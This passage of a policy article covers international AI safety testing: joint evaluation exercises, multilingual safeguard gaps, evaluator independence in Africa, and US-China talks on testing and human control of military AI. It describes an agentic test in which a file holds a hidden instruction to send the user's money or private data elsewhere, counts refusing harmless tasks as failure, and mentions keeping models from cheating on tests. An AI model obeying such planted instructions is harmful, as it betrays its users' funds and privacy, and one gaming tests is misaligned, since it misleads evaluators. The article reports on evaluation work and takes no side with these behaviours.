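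The cost need not be high either. UK AISI estimated that running V4 once through its simulated network attack would cost $1.19 at DeepSeek's advertised prices. Getting access to the tests is harder, because UK AISI built the simulation and CAISI holds the PortBench questions. Developers also decide who may examine a closed model. CAISI has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, as Tanner and colleagues note, but most governments have nothing similar.

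China has started a rival effort. In July 2026 a Chinese government research academy invited organisations around the world to pool their benchmarks and testing resources, Tanner and colleagues report. If the Chinese effort and the Western network each develop their own protocol, countries aligned with neither will have two sets of results and no common rule for comparing them. The chemical system worked partly because exporters wanted to pay for one test instead of ten. DeepSeek might also want a single test, but it would have to trust the laboratory, and CAISI tests its models without being asked.

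### What the joint exercises found

The network has run three joint exercises to see whether its members can test a model together. In the first, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1. The second covered ten languages and about 6,000 newly translated prompts. It found that a model's safeguards could be stronger in one language than in another, and that a second model marked the answers more reliably in some languages than in others. A British test in English may therefore falsely reassure a government whose citizens speak Kiswahili.

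The third exercise, on AI agents, shows how such a test works. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two strands. Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of private information, and UK AISI led the one on cyberattacks. Singapore's strand used 158 tasks. Some openly asked the agent to do harm, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or private data to someone else.

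Members translated the tasks from English into eight languages, and native speakers checked the translations. Two models acted as agents, and two others marked their behaviour as safe or unsafe. People then marked the same records so the researchers could measure how often the automatic markers were wrong. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task because a file contained a malicious order.

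Most of the lessons were about method. To translate the tests, the members had to agree on which parts of the code a programmer in Korea or Kenya would write in the local language. The tools were simulated, so no money was sent and no files were deleted, which kept the test safe but made it less realistic. The cyber strand included separate analyses of how much prompt wording mattered and of bugs in the test machines. Seah and colleagues say that ranking the models was never the main aim. That made it easier for governments to cooperate, since no country's product would be ranked below another's.

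The exercises have not shown that members would accept one another's findings. No member had to rely on a result that hurt its own companies. The United States did not take part in the third exercise, although it still belongs to the network and its agency published some of the practices the members had agreed on.

Taking part also didn't give every country the same control. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the published record of all three exercises and lists what each of the ten members did. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, marked answers at first and later designed ten fraud tasks with their own tools, but the record doesn't show it running a model. The paper notes that this doesn't prove Kenya couldn't have done so.

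Deciding what to test is different from controlling the computers, data and money that the test depends on. In twelve African evaluation projects, researchers who decided what to test but didn't control these resources were at most partly independent. This distinction is useful for judging participation in general. Kenya's contribution made the test more relevant to Kenyans, and its government may consider the process fairer as a result. But having written some of the questions won't let Kenyan officials check a result they later doubt, whereas running even a small part of the test in Kenya would.

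The African sample covers only projects that left a public record, so it can't show how common each arrangement is. Adan and colleagues also cite a UN estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have the computing power they need. Shared computers would help, as long as their owner can't cut off an evaluator for publishing an unwelcome result.

### The US-China dialogue and military AI

The United States and China began discussing exchanging testing practices in autumn 2026. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, described a new dialogue on what the Trump administration calls superintelligence. He expected the two governments to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two governments had also agreed to set up a direct channel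 to alert each other to serious incidents.

Exchanging testing methods requires less of a government than accepting another country's results. CAISI could explain how it stops a model from cheating without revealing its secret questions, and a Chinese laboratory could adopt the method without accepting CAISI's findings about DeepSeek. If both sides later tested the same open model by the same method, their scores would be comparable, and any disagreement would be easier to trace. In late November the exchange was still a plan, and neither government had announced a joint test.

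Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (News, *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions*, 2026). VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese account was more general. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi urged the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control". The quoted passage does not mention weapons.

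An unwritten understanding can still be useful, because both governments would lose from a war that a machine started by mistake. But they could sincerely agree to Bessent's wording and mean different things by it. "Involved" might mean that an officer studies each target or that he approves a list of a hundred. In a 2018 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, China defined the weapons that most concerned it so narrowly that the definition excluded any weapon a human could switch off. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under pressure might come to simply follow the machine's recommendations. He also said that China's army wants AI so it can decide faster than its enemies, and officers who stop to think slow those decisions.

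Secrecy rules out most of the checks that work for civilian models. If an army let a rival test the software that identifies its targets, the rival could search for ways to fool it, such as a paint pattern that makes a tank look like a lorry. Even an accurate failure rate would help an enemy, who would attack in fog if the software often failed then. So neither side will hand over its models, test data or detailed results, and the UN panel can't step in because its mandate excludes military AI.

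A seismometer can record a nuclear explosion in another country, but nothing about a missile in flight shows whether a person approved the launch. Software is also easy to change. An army could show inspectors a system that requires an officer to confirm every strike, then install a version without that step the same evening.

One weaker check is for governments to publish their rules, as the Pentagon does in Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Tanner and colleagues report that in June Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. Chinese officials will be able to compare the new wording with what Bessent said, but they can't see whether commanders obey it. Still, a public rule gives American lawyers and members of Congress something to enforce.

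Foreigners can also test the civilian models that some military tools are built on. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built an intelligence tool on Meta's Llama, which anyone can download. A weakness in the original model may remain in the military version, though foreign testers would not see the army's own changes.

The American and Chinese governments could exchange test procedures without sharing results. Their officers could tell each other whether they test their systems under radio jamming, how quickly an operator can cancel an attack, and whether the people who approve a system are independent of those who built it. Neither side could verify most of these claims, but specific answers are harder to fake consistently than a promise of human control, and one side might learn of a precaution it had missed.

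Sealed records would go further. Each army could log every decision in which AI played a part and regularly give the other side a hash of the log, which wouldn't reveal the log's contents. After an accident, it could release the relevant entries to show that an officer had given the order, and the other side could confirm that nobody had changed them since. This wouldn't expose an army that kept false records from the start or left a system out, but it would make it much harder to invent an innocent explanation afterward.

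The incident channel could carry such evidence if both sides use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined.
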